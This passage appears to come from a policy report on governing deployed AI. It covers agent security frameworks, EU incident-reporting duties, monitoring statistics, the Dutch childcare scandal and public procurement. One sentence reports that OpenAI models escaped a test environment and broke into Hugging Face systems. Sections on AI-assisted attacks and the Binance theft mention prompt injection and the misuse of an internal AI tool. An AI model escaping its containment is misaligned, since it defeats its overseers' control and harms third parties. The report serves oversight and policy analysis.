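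- **Approval.** A person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages, as well as unusual behaviour.
- **Suppliers.** Contracts cover security and data protection. If a product lacks features such as limited-access keys and logs of the agent's actions, the deployer looks for another, builds its own or keeps the agent away from sensitive data.
- **Rollout.** The deployer tests whole workflows, including whether the agent asks for approval when it should, and then starts with experienced users or lower-risk systems.

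Under the rule on identity, a caseworker who may see only her own district's claims shouldn't be able to get other districts' claims by asking an agent. But IMDA acknowledges that current login systems handle agents badly. These systems usually fix permissions in advance, while an agent may work for several people with different permissions, or create other agents to do parts of its task.

IMDA also accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent when many are running, and recommends keeping approval requests short and auditing whether approvals remain effective. Because people tend to over-trust automated systems (automation bias), an agency gains more from removing a permission the agent rarely needs than from asking a caseworker to approve each use.

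The regulator updated the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version separates the responsibilities of companies that supply agent platforms from those of companies that build applications. It suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. It also helps deployers choose between controls based on fixed rules and those that rely on a model or prompt. It recommends managing even small changes carefully, because their effects can spread through a complex system.

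The framework sets no thresholds, so a bank that follows it decides for itself which payments are high-stakes, and could set the cutoff at €50,000 to save its staff trouble. Omitting thresholds is reasonable in advice that covers both hospitals and airlines, but it would make the framework hard to enforce if a government turned it into law.

Security agencies elsewhere give similar advice. In May 2026, American and Australian agencies and their partners published guidance that recommends building in security from the start and using AI agents for lower-risk tasks first, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has issued interim advice to give agents distinct identities and limited permissions, according to Darktrace's *AI agents securing the path from intent to action*.

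### What EU law adds

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, so they must install updates or isolate the system if the instructions require it. The article itself doesn't mention permissions, filters or security updates. The Act makes the provider mainly responsible for cybersecurity. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. This seems to cover prompt injection, although the article doesn't use the term. But the provider of a benefits assistant may not know which databases an agency will connect it to, and those connections largely determine how much an attacker can steal.

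Other EU laws fill much of this gap:

| Law | Who has the duties | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health, energy and transport, and central government bodies | Access control, handling of software flaws, suppliers' security and, where appropriate, multi-step logins |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Access only for legitimate and approved functions, regular testing and terms for technology contracts |
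| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that process personal data | Security that suits the risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | Makers, importers and distributors of software and connected devices | Secure design, and security updates from the maker during a support period |

None of these laws was written for AI agents, but they cover the networks and data that agents use. A large Lisbon hospital, for example, already has to control who and what can reach its patient records. Coverage is weakest for small organisations. A recruitment agency with 20 employees is generally outside NIS2, so it has only the broad data protection duty, with little detail on how to meet it. NIS2 also depends on national legislation, which many member states failed to pass by the October 2024 deadline.

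Data protection law plays a similar role outside Europe. 이 explains that a company in South Korea has to take security measures for the personal data it handles and supervise any outside AI firm that processes that data on its behalf. Buying from a famous technology company is no defence, and a contract clause that makes the supplier responsible doesn't replace the company's own legal duties.

### Attacks that use AI

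Ordinary security also protects deployers from attackers who use AI. Britain's NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were taking AI tools designed for security testing and running them on cheap open models, or on hosted models through illegal resellers. Such resale means that developers can lose control over who uses their hosted models too.

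The tools worked faster and more thoroughly than people, but they exploited familiar weaknesses. The agency concluded that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and it covers only attacks the agency knew about. Organisations still have the difficult job of applying good practice thoroughly, because an attacker can now find in minutes an unprotected connection that nobody had noticed for years. The attacks were noisy, which made them easy to detect, but the agency warned that later tools may be stealthier.

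A week later the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, even though the testers hadn't planted a flaw for them to find. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. The November finding may therefore not hold for long. A provincial hospital that takes weeks to install an update would struggle to keep up, so its best first step is probably to disconnect systems that don't need the internet.

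Even specialists can leave out basic limits. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* describes an incident at the AI Security Institute in which agents had unrestricted access to the internet. The article calls human review and good security practice critical to limiting the damage, and treats human vigilance as more important than technical barriers when agents are more capable. The evidence on human reviewers gives reason to doubt that ranking, and a block on internet access works even when nobody is paying attention.

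### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* summarises the exchange's account. The operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, then drained the money through a third engineer's. On 20 October, according to the security executive Ori Segal, they used one of Binance's AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

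People disagree about how much AI mattered in the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to it by saying that AI was making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quotes a commentator who saw it as the start of a wave of AI attacks. The day before Binance published its account, 이 wrote that because the exchange was so well defended, the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, though nobody had confirmed this.

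Segal argues that only the victim's AI tool was new. The other steps, which included a malicious file, reused login details and an overly broad permission to deploy software, didn't require a model. Neither Zhao nor Segal is neutral, since blaming AI makes Binance look better than blaming its permissions would, and Segal's company sells security software. Both claims could be true, because AI may have sped up steps that hackers could have taken without it.

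Segal's argument about what other deployers should learn is stronger. A narrower deployment permission would have hindered the hackers whether or not they used AI. His description of the AI tool's role fits a stolen login as well as prompt injection, so the theft is weak evidence about injection. It does show that an internal assistant needs the same limits as an employee's account. According to 이, Binance said that the attackers had exploited a gap in its transaction approval system and had not obtained its private keys. An approval step therefore protects money only if an intruder can't tamper with it.

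Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. He points out that an employee who ran a fake recruiter's file has a reason not to report it, because doing so means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

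## Monitoring, suspension and incident reporting

A €500 payment limit caps how much money a benefits assistant can lose in an afternoon, but it doesn't stop the assistant from wrongly refusing claims every day for months. Someone has to notice that the system has got worse, stop it if necessary and tell whoever can repair it.

### The EU duty step by step

Article 26(5) and (6) of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, require the deployer of a high-risk system to:

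1. Monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe and, where relevant, send the provider what it learns.
2. Suspend use if following the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
3. Report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authority.
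4. Take over the provider's reporting duties under Article 73 if it can't reach the provider.
5. Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as that article's start date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them start later, so it probably has little effect until then.

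The first step depends heavily on the provider. If the Warsaw firm's instructions only recommend looking at the CV sorter's error messages, the Lisbon hospital can comply without checking whom the tool rejects. The firm must run its own monitoring system, but that system may rely on data from deployers, so each side could wait for the other.

A deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous, even without proof. The Act sets no error rate at which a deployer must stop, and stopping can also do harm. If the assistant wrongly refuses 6% of claims and tired caseworkers would wrongly refuse 5%, a suspension that delays every payment by a month may leave claimants worse off. A hospital that has dismissed most of its recruiters may have nobody to take over. A January 2026 draft guide from China's cybersecurity standards committee addresses this more directly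 by recommending planning, before the system goes live, for an emergency shutdown, a switch to a backup and a return to an earlier version.

Logs let investigators reconstruct what happened, but six months is a short time to keep them, because a nurse may learn of a pattern of rejections a year after her own. If the CV sorter runs on the Warsaw firm's servers, the hospital may not control the logs, so its contract should give it access. The most useful record would show the input, the model version, the recommendation and what the reviewer did in response.

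### Serious incidents and deadlines

A serious incident is a failure or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The maximum reporting periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

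| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

An incomplete first report is acceptable. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" as a 24-hour limit. It also treats a provider who doesn't answer within 24 hours as unreachable. If a hospital's supplier is closed for a long weekend, the hospital could therefore have to report an incident itself, without access to the system's internals.

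The draft counts indirect harm, such as an injury that follows when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. A CV sorter's exclusion of an ethnic group would qualify, but its unfair rejection of one nurse probably wouldn't. An assistant that wrongly refuses claimants at random could trigger the duty to suspend, but it might never cause a reportable incident, however many it refuses, unless one of them falls seriously ill as a result.

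The draft also excludes harm caused by users' wrong and unexpected use of a system. The exclusion is reasonable, but it gives the Warsaw firm a reason to blame the hospital's cut-off score.

After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include software updates and changes to log files. If the system runs on another company's hosted model, that company might replace the version that failed before anyone has examined it. The provider would need a contract that lets it keep the old version available.

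### Incident reporting in China and ASEAN

China's deadlines are in hours. Its rules on network incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, cover anyone who runs a network or provides services through one in China. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, a translation, gives these limits:

| Who reports | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour |
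| Central government bodies | 2 hours |
| Other operators | 4 hours |

An operator that doesn't yet know the cause may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It then sends a full analysis within 30 days after the incident is resolved. Operators must also require their security and maintenance suppliers, by contract, to tell them about incidents.

The duty to report covers software faults as well as attacks, but only for larger incidents. One threshold, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, is a disruption of essential services that affects over 30% of the people in a prefecture. Such rules suit outages, such as a hospital network that stops working, but would rarely catch an assistant that keeps running while refusing people it should help.

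Generative AI services have additional guidance from September 2025, described in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, under which providers grade incidents and report the more serious ones immediately. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, providers must also stop generating illegal content at once and correct the model, for example by retraining it. An integrator that calls someone else's hosted model can stop the output but needs the developer to retrain the model.

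ASEAN sets no deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and its 2025 guide does not require deployers to report them. The guide recommends that the region agree how to define, track, document and report incidents, and suggests matching the amount of reporting to an incident's severity. Shared definitions would let Malaysia and Thailand, for example, recognise when they had the same problem.

### Why a deployer may not notice

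Deployers never learn whether many of their decisions were right. A bank eventually learns which borrowers default, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The Lisbon hospital won't see how a rejected nurse would have performed. It can check its decisions only by having someone judge a sample of cases again without seeing the tool's ranking.

Complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring. Suppose an assistant's wrongful refusals rise from four a day to 12, and 2% of the people affected complain to someone who reopens the case. Successful complaints would rise from about one every 12 working days to one every four, a change that a busy manager could easily miss.

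The system can also change without the deployer's knowledge, because an update to a hosted model or to the integrator's instructions may leave the caseworker's screen looking the same. An agency that doesn't hear about updates could run its saved test cases every night instead of after each update. It still needs to check live cases, since the claims may change even if the system doesn't.

### How long detection takes

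Suppose an assistant decides 200 claims a day and staff check 20 of them at random. If its error rate jumps from 2% to 6%, wrong decisions rise from four a day to 12, so eight more people are harmed each day.

On average they used to find 0.4 errors a day and now find 1.2. A single error proves little, because even at the old rate the chance of finding at least one was:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The agency needs a rule for when to investigate. A strict rule delays investigations, while a loose one produces so many false alarms that staff may start to ignore it.

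| Cases checked a day | Investigate after finding, in one day | False alarm about every | Average time to detect the rise | Extra people harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 errors | 17 working days | 3 working days | 24 |
| 20 | 3 errors | 141 working days | 9 working days | 70 |
| 50 | 5 errors | 311 working days | 6 working days | 45 |

With 20 checks and the three-error rule, there is still about a 9% chance that nobody has noticed after 20 working days, by which time 160 more people have received wrong decisions. Checking 50 cases gives faster detection and fewer false alarms than that rule, but takes two and a half times as much work.

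These figures assume that the checkers recognise every error. If they catch only half, the three-error rule takes about 48 working days on average, and roughly 380 extra people are harmed. Halving the checkers' accuracy makes detection more than five times slower, so an agency with little money may do better to give checkers more time per case than more cases. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly. If the whole rise fell on claimants with foreign documents, a sample of their cases would reveal it much sooner.

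### What mandatory reporting has achieved

Medical devices have the longest record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve a device. Some reports have led to fixes. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency traced many of the problems to faulty software and design, and tightened its requirements for new pumps.

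The record is also incomplete and often late. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of device problems in hospitals, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. In a 2025 *BMJ* study of more than four million manufacturer reports, Everhart and colleagues found that about 71% had arrived within the legal limit of 30 days, while about 9% had taken more than six months.

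Reports on medical AI are scarcer still. In 2025, Babic and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that 823 AI devices were linked to only 943 reports between 2010 and 2023, and that fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of those reports. The other devices may have been very safe, but the reporting system was built for equipment that visibly breaks, and a model that misses a few more tumours each month still appears to its users to be working.

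Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In roughly the first ten months, companies filed 392 reports on driver assistance, 273 of them about Teslas. NHTSA warned against using the counts to rank manufacturers, partly because only some cars automatically send crash data to their manufacturer. A company that monitors its products well can therefore look more dangerous than one that monitors them poorly.

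Investigations have led to recalls, with mixed results. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 after NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, but the regulator opened another inquiry four months later because crashes had continued after the fix. Companies can also leave serious details out of their incident reports. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles and paid a $1.5 million penalty.

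### Fear of liability

A deployer has good reasons not to report a fault. The report may become evidence in a lawsuit, start an inspection or embarrass the manager who bought the system, and silence may look safer if few people know about the fault. China's rules address this by allowing lighter penalties, or none, for operators that took proper precautions and reported on time, and heavier penalties for those whose late or false reports cause significant harm.

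Aviation offers a different approach. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The system has collected over two million reports, but it is hard to tell how much of aviation's improved safety is due to it.

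The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot who reports a near miss is also protecting their own life, whereas a benefits manager doesn't suffer from a wrongful refusal. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Confidentiality would also be wrong for a claimant who needs to know that an agency's error cost her a month's rent. A sensible arrangement would keep reports of actual serious harm compulsory and add a confidential channel for near misses, such as a wrong refusal that a caseworker caught in time. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to report near misses.

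### Reports from small countries

A caseworker in Kigali who finds a fault in an AI assistant would probably report it to the local integrator. The integrator might tell the cloud company that hosts the model, which might tell the developer. Each of the three has other customers and may decide the fault lies elsewhere. If the developer released the model's weights, it can fix the next version but not the copy the caseworker is using.

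Regulators of large markets can demand information about incidents from developers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office, but argues that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what they changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It can follow up by fining a developer or removing a model from the EU market. Rwanda could also ban a model, but the developer would lose far less than it would from an EU ban.

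A smaller body can still get results if it has good evidence and a larger regulator is interested. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to document about 20 occasions when Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed a stopped school bus, including several after a software update meant to prevent this. NHTSA was already investigating, and Waymo announced a recall that December.

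An agency in Kigali could likewise send the developer 20 claims, with personal details removed, that reliably produce the wrong answer. A developer can act much more easily on a fault it can reproduce than on a complaint that the model "works badly" in Kinyarwanda. If the developer ignores the cases, the agency could send them to the AI Office or to other African regulators whose deployers use the same model. The strongest tool the agency controls alone is probably its contract with the integrator, which could set a deadline for replying to serious reports and let the agency withhold payment until the fault is fixed.

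## Public bodies as buyers and users

An agency in Kigali can withhold payment from an integrator whose assistant keeps failing, but a claimant can't take her claim to a different benefits agency. A bank that rejects good borrowers loses some of them to other banks, so it has at least a weak commercial reason to fix its credit model. A benefits agency has no competitors and so lacks that reason. Its decisions also have legal force, so when it stops a family's income or orders the family to repay money, the decision stands unless an official or a court reverses it.

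Few private deployers have as much buying power as the state, which often buys for hundreds of offices at once and can put safety terms in those contracts without passing a law. EU law places some extra duties on public bodies, such as assessing a high-risk system's effects on people's rights and checking that the system is in the EU's database.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021 involved a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked from government documents and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The tax authority, which paid the benefit, adopted the model in 2013. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher risk scores. The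 model also learned from experience. If staff mostly investigated the people it flagged, most of the errors they found would have been among those people, and the model would have learned from a skewed record.

When the model selected parents, the tax authority suspended their benefits and investigated them. It asked for more evidence but refused to explain what was missing. A missing signature or a late payment to the childcare provider could lead the authority to demand immediate payment of a large sum. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them, so it had a reason to collect whether or not the accusation was right.

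Several safeguards could have stopped this, and none did so in time.

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Assessment before use | The tax authority did not assess the risks to human rights |
| Human review | A civil servant checked each flagged case but couldn't see why the model had flagged it |
| Explanation | Parents couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong |
| Outside supervision | Several bodies each had part of the job, and none had binding powers over human rights |
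| Courts | Judges upheld repayment demands far larger than the error |

The courts' failure is the most surprising. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, who said that a parent unable to justify €10 should not have had to repay €10,000. He said the law didn't require the tax office to make such demands, and the courts didn't have to approve them.

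The Venice Commission (2021), which advises European states on constitutional law, found serious failings in all branches of government but concluded that the rule of law did eventually work, through the ombudsman, a parliamentary committee and new legislation. However, the public learned of the scandal only in 2018, after some families had lost their homes.

The model was only one cause of the harm, because even a perfectly fair model would have sent some parents into a system that punished small mistakes severely. A better contract probably wouldn't have helped, since the tax authority's own programmers seem to have worked on the model. The authority could have removed the citizenship input or shown staff the reasons for a score, but chose to do neither.

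Amnesty International (2026) now wants governments to ban risk profiling in the detection of social security fraud, even when a person makes the final decision. In May 2026 a Dutch commission also urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). A ban would prevent one biased model from affecting a whole country, but an agency without a model still has to choose whom to investigate, and Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were biased too.

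### China's guidelines for government offices

By early 2025, at least 72 Chinese local governments had deployed models from DeepSeek, according to China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. In October the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, published advice for government departments at every level. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) suggest 13 kinds of use, from drafting documents and answering the public's questions to supporting law enforcement and predicting disasters. The main recommendations are:

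- **Choice of model.** For general tasks, such as answering questions, departments should use only models that have completed a filing. For specialised work they may train a model on their own data.
- **Shared platforms.** Provinces run a common platform, and cities follow their province's requirements. Counties should "in principle" use the higher government's models and computing power instead of building their own.
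- **Assisting role.** Models support staff and don't replace them.
- **Warnings.** The screen prominently displays the model's limitations, and departments label what it generates.
- **Review of answers.** Services for the public need a review process, which can include staff checks, automatic filters and comparing the answers of several models.
- **Attacks.** Departments detect and block prompt injection, as well as floods of requests meant to exhaust the system.
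- **Testing and emergencies.** Departments test a system before launch, monitor it, audit its logs and prepare an emergency plan.
- **Secrecy.** Staff keep state secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models.

Many of these sentences use "shall", but the guidelines describe themselves as a "basic reference" and contain no penalties. The binding duties come from other rules that the guidelines mention. If a county offers residents a chatbot, the Interim Measures apply, including any filing and security assessment they require. Secrecy law applies to every office. A county that uses an unfiled model only to draft internal memos goes against the guidelines but does not necessarily break a law. In practice, a county would probably treat the advice on shared platforms as an order, because it depends on the province for money and approval.

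The guidelines cover leaks, attacks and wrong answers thoroughly, but are less helpful to people who receive a wrong decision. They recommend collecting feedback from users, but don't recommend giving refused claimants reasons or an appeal. They also don't define "supportive". The Dutch model was supportive in the sense that it picked cases for a person to review. A department could satisfy this part of the guidelines even if its caseworkers approved scores they didn't understand.

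Unusually, the guidelines warn departments against forcing staff to use AI, building duplicate systems and chasing novelty. The warning is sensible because an office under pressure to show that it uses AI has little reason to stop using a bad system.

### What a contract can secure

A contract can create duties that the law doesn't, or create them sooner. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) turn many of the AI Act's requirements for providers into promises to the buyer. A public hospital in Lisbon that signs them for a hiring system in December 2026 can enforce those promises immediately, without waiting for a regulator to act or for the Act's rules on hiring systems to start a year later.

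The clauses are voluntary, as IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes, and the Commission calls them a working document rather than its official position. A lighter version covers AI that isn't high-risk. The table compares the clauses with what a careful buyer might add.

| Subject | EU model clauses | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Test access | On request, the supplier tests the system in the buyer's own environment. It tests against measures and thresholds set in advance. | The buyer can run its own cases before paying |
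| Changes | The supplier updates the documents at least after every substantial modification | Advance notice of every model update, with time to re-test |
| Logs | The supplier keeps the logs it controls for the whole contract, then hands them over. Real-time access is optional. | Real-time access as standard |
| Audit | The buyer can audit once a year or after a substantial modification, and can publish the conclusions | Similar rights against the company that hosts the model |
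| Exit | The supplier returns the buyer's data in a common format. Helping the buyer to manage risks afterwards is optional. | Help with moving to another supplier, and continued service until the move is complete |

The clauses on logs and audits go well beyond the Act, which requires deployers to keep logs for only six months and doesn't give them a general right to audit a supplier. If an audit finds faults, the supplier must fix them within a reasonable period or it breaches the contract. But the buyer pays for the auditor and normally also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, so a small town may never use its right to an audit.

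The clause on changes is weaker, because a buyer who wants notice of updates short of a substantial modification has to add that requirement to the contract. The promise to cover legal claims is limited to intellectual property, data protection and "equivalent rights", which may not include a rejected nurse's discrimination claim.

The EU model clauses leave some of the hardest work to the buyer. They require an appropriate level of accuracy, but the annex for the figure is blank. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, adds that the official commentary gives little help with applying the clauses or fitting them into the rest of a contract. A public body that doesn't know what error rate to demand could attach all the clauses and still buy a poor system.

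### Government rules in Southeast Asia and Africa

Singapore combines contracts with central rules for its own officials. MCI (2024), as the digital ministry was then called, told parliament that the government matches its safeguards to the sensitivity of the data:

- Highly sensitive data and applications stay off the internet.
- For other sensitive data, agencies may fine-tune open models but must run them on government machines.
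- For less sensitive data, agencies may use commercial models, under contracts that cover matters such as not keeping the data and limits on training other models with them.

In July 2026, MDDI (2026) confirmed that this approach still applied and that technical and contractual safeguards were mandatory. The rules for public agencies are therefore much stricter than Singapore's voluntary framework for companies' use of AI agents.

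A member of parliament asked in April 2026 whether a foreign government could force a foreign supplier to hand over citizens' data. MDDI (2026) replied that measures such as encryption, limited access and, for some data, storage in a required location help prevent this. The technical measures probably matter more than the contract, because a court order at home may force a supplier to break its promise to Singapore but can't make it hand over data it never kept.

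In Malaysia, JDN's *Guidelines for the Adoption of AI in the Public Sector* divide systems into four risk levels, prohibit social scoring, and place strict controls on uses in health and law enforcement. A central team advises agencies. Keat, Samy and colleagues (2025) interviewed AI practitioners in government and industry for *Responsible procurement of AI applications* and concluded that existing security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 don't adequately cover language models and agents. An agency that accepts a supplier's security certificate as proof of safety may therefore miss the risks specific to AI.

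The African Union leaves it to governments to fill the gaps in their standards for buying AI. Existing purchasing rules can also work against local suppliers. Research ICT Africa's *Procurement as a justice failure* argues that bundled contracts and demands for a long track record favour multinational companies, and that governments then lose influence over the systems they use.

### How purchases escape review

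Contract terms can't protect anyone if an office gets its AI without negotiating a contract. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who handled technology or purchasing in seven American cities (*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, 2024). Five of the cities couldn't build their own AI, so they depended on suppliers.

A formal purchase has several stages at which someone can ask about safety. The city publishes its requirements, companies submit proposals, staff score them, and lawyers negotiate a contract. But employees described several ways in which AI arrived without some or all of these stages:

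- **Cheap purchases.** Staff could buy anything below a certain price with a government payment card.
- **Free tools and gifts.** An employee could simply open ChatGPT. The software company Palantir gave New Orleans a predictive policing system as a donation.
- **Borrowed contracts.** A city could join another government's existing contract, often without renegotiating the terms.
- **Updates.** Suppliers added AI features to software that a city already used, and some wouldn't let it opt out.

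Cities set price limits because they use cost as a rough measure of risk. This works for office furniture, but a chatbot subscription that costs $20 a month can influence thousands of benefit decisions. In some cities, the staff responsible for overseeing AI didn't know which tools their colleagues were using.

Formal purchases often went badly too. Suppliers refused to say how accurate their systems were for different groups, or whether they would train models on the city's data. One city that couldn't reach its supplier found that its contract allowed only five support calls. Cities usually had to sign before they could try a system, and when problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had accepted.

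Three of the cities had created a separate AI review, which could also cover free and cheap tools. Its value depended on the reviewers' authority. In one city, policy made the review compulsory, and an official turned down a product when the supplier called basic performance figures "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier hadn't met the city's standards.

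Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities outside the formal process. Their 19 interviews can't establish the share, and their sample leaned towards large cities they could reach through contacts. Small towns have fewer specialists and may well do worse. Earlier studies cited in the paper found related problems among officials who buy AI in Kenya, Uganda and the US federal government, including poor knowledge of AI's risks and a lack of clear standards.

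### One platform or many

A central platform makes better use of scarce skills. Singapore's government runs a chatbot called Pair Chat, which about 80% of its 150,000 officers had tried by November 2025, according to MDDI (2025). One team can test it, secure it and negotiate with suppliers, so small agencies don't have to do this alone. GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI* describes how federal agencies in the United States, by contrast, apply the same AI policy according to their own capacity, with inconsistent results.

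The drawback of a shared platform is that a fault in it affects everyone who uses it. Suppose a province has 50 counties. If each buys its own benefits assistant, and each assistant has a 10% chance of a serious fault, an average of five counties will have a faulty one. If a skilled provincial team can cut that chance to 4% for a single shared assistant, the average falls to two counties, but there is now a 4% chance that all 50 have the fault at once. If the counties' choices were independent, that chance would be practically zero.

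The AI assistants that counties choose for themselves often aren't independent of one another. If most counties build theirs on the same model, they share its faults, and each county has less skill to find those faults than a central buyer would. Local choice spreads the risk only if offices choose different models, or at least set them up differently.

A shared platform can also reveal rare faults sooner. If an assistant mishandles one claim in 2,000, a county that decides 500 claims a month will see the problem about once every four months and may dismiss it as bad luck. The province's 50 counties together will see about 12 cases a month. But the province benefits only if counties report their errors to it and someone there looks for patterns.

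This is a reason to centralise the work that needs specialists, such as security, testing and contracts, while letting each office decide whether the system suits its cases. China's guidelines partly follow this approach, since departments choose uses that fit local conditions even when they share a model. A county also needs the power to stop using the platform for its own claims. If only the province can switch the assistant off, a county has to wait for permission even after discovering that the assistant is refusing people with foreign documents. The province should try updates in two or three counties before installing them in all 50.

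### How much a small state can demand

American cities with more than 500,000 residents struggled to get basic information from suppliers, so Rwanda can't expect a frontier developer to redesign a model for it. The government has more influence over a local integrator, whose largest customer may be a ministry. That ministry can reasonably require the integrator to provide logs, a trial on the ministry's own cases and a deadline for fixing faults. It should mainly ask the developer for the documents already prepared for European buyers.

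An agency that keeps its data, instructions and test cases in a form that works with other models can credibly threaten to switch suppliers, or to run an open-weight model on its own machines. Singapore has engineers who can do this. A state without them could pay a local company or a regional centre to keep an alternative ready, but the state would have to test that alternative as well.

Joint purchasing spreads the fixed costs of testing and negotiation. Suppose ten countries each want an AI assistant that costs $200,000 a year, and that testing it and negotiating a good contract costs $300,000. A country buying alone would spend more on testing and negotiation than on a year's use. Together, the ten would spend 15% of their combined first-year price, plus the cost of a small trial in each country to cover its own languages and laws.

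Public bodies can ask suppliers a shared set of questions and still get inadequate answers. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public bodies, gives suppliers a form with 23 questions about their AI products. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms. Suppliers often described clearly what their products were for, but 21 forms contained no performance results and 22 gave little or no relevant information about training data. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. None of the reported results came from a publicly available test set.

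The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, and some suppliers treated them as advertising. It mainly checked that the forms were complete and left members to judge the answers. Some officials found the forms useful for starting a conversation with a supplier. But a supplier that answered vaguely could still sell to any member willing to buy, so the coalition's size gave it little bargaining power. A group of buyers would have more bargaining power if its members agreed to reject any bid without results on a shared test and ran part of the test themselves.

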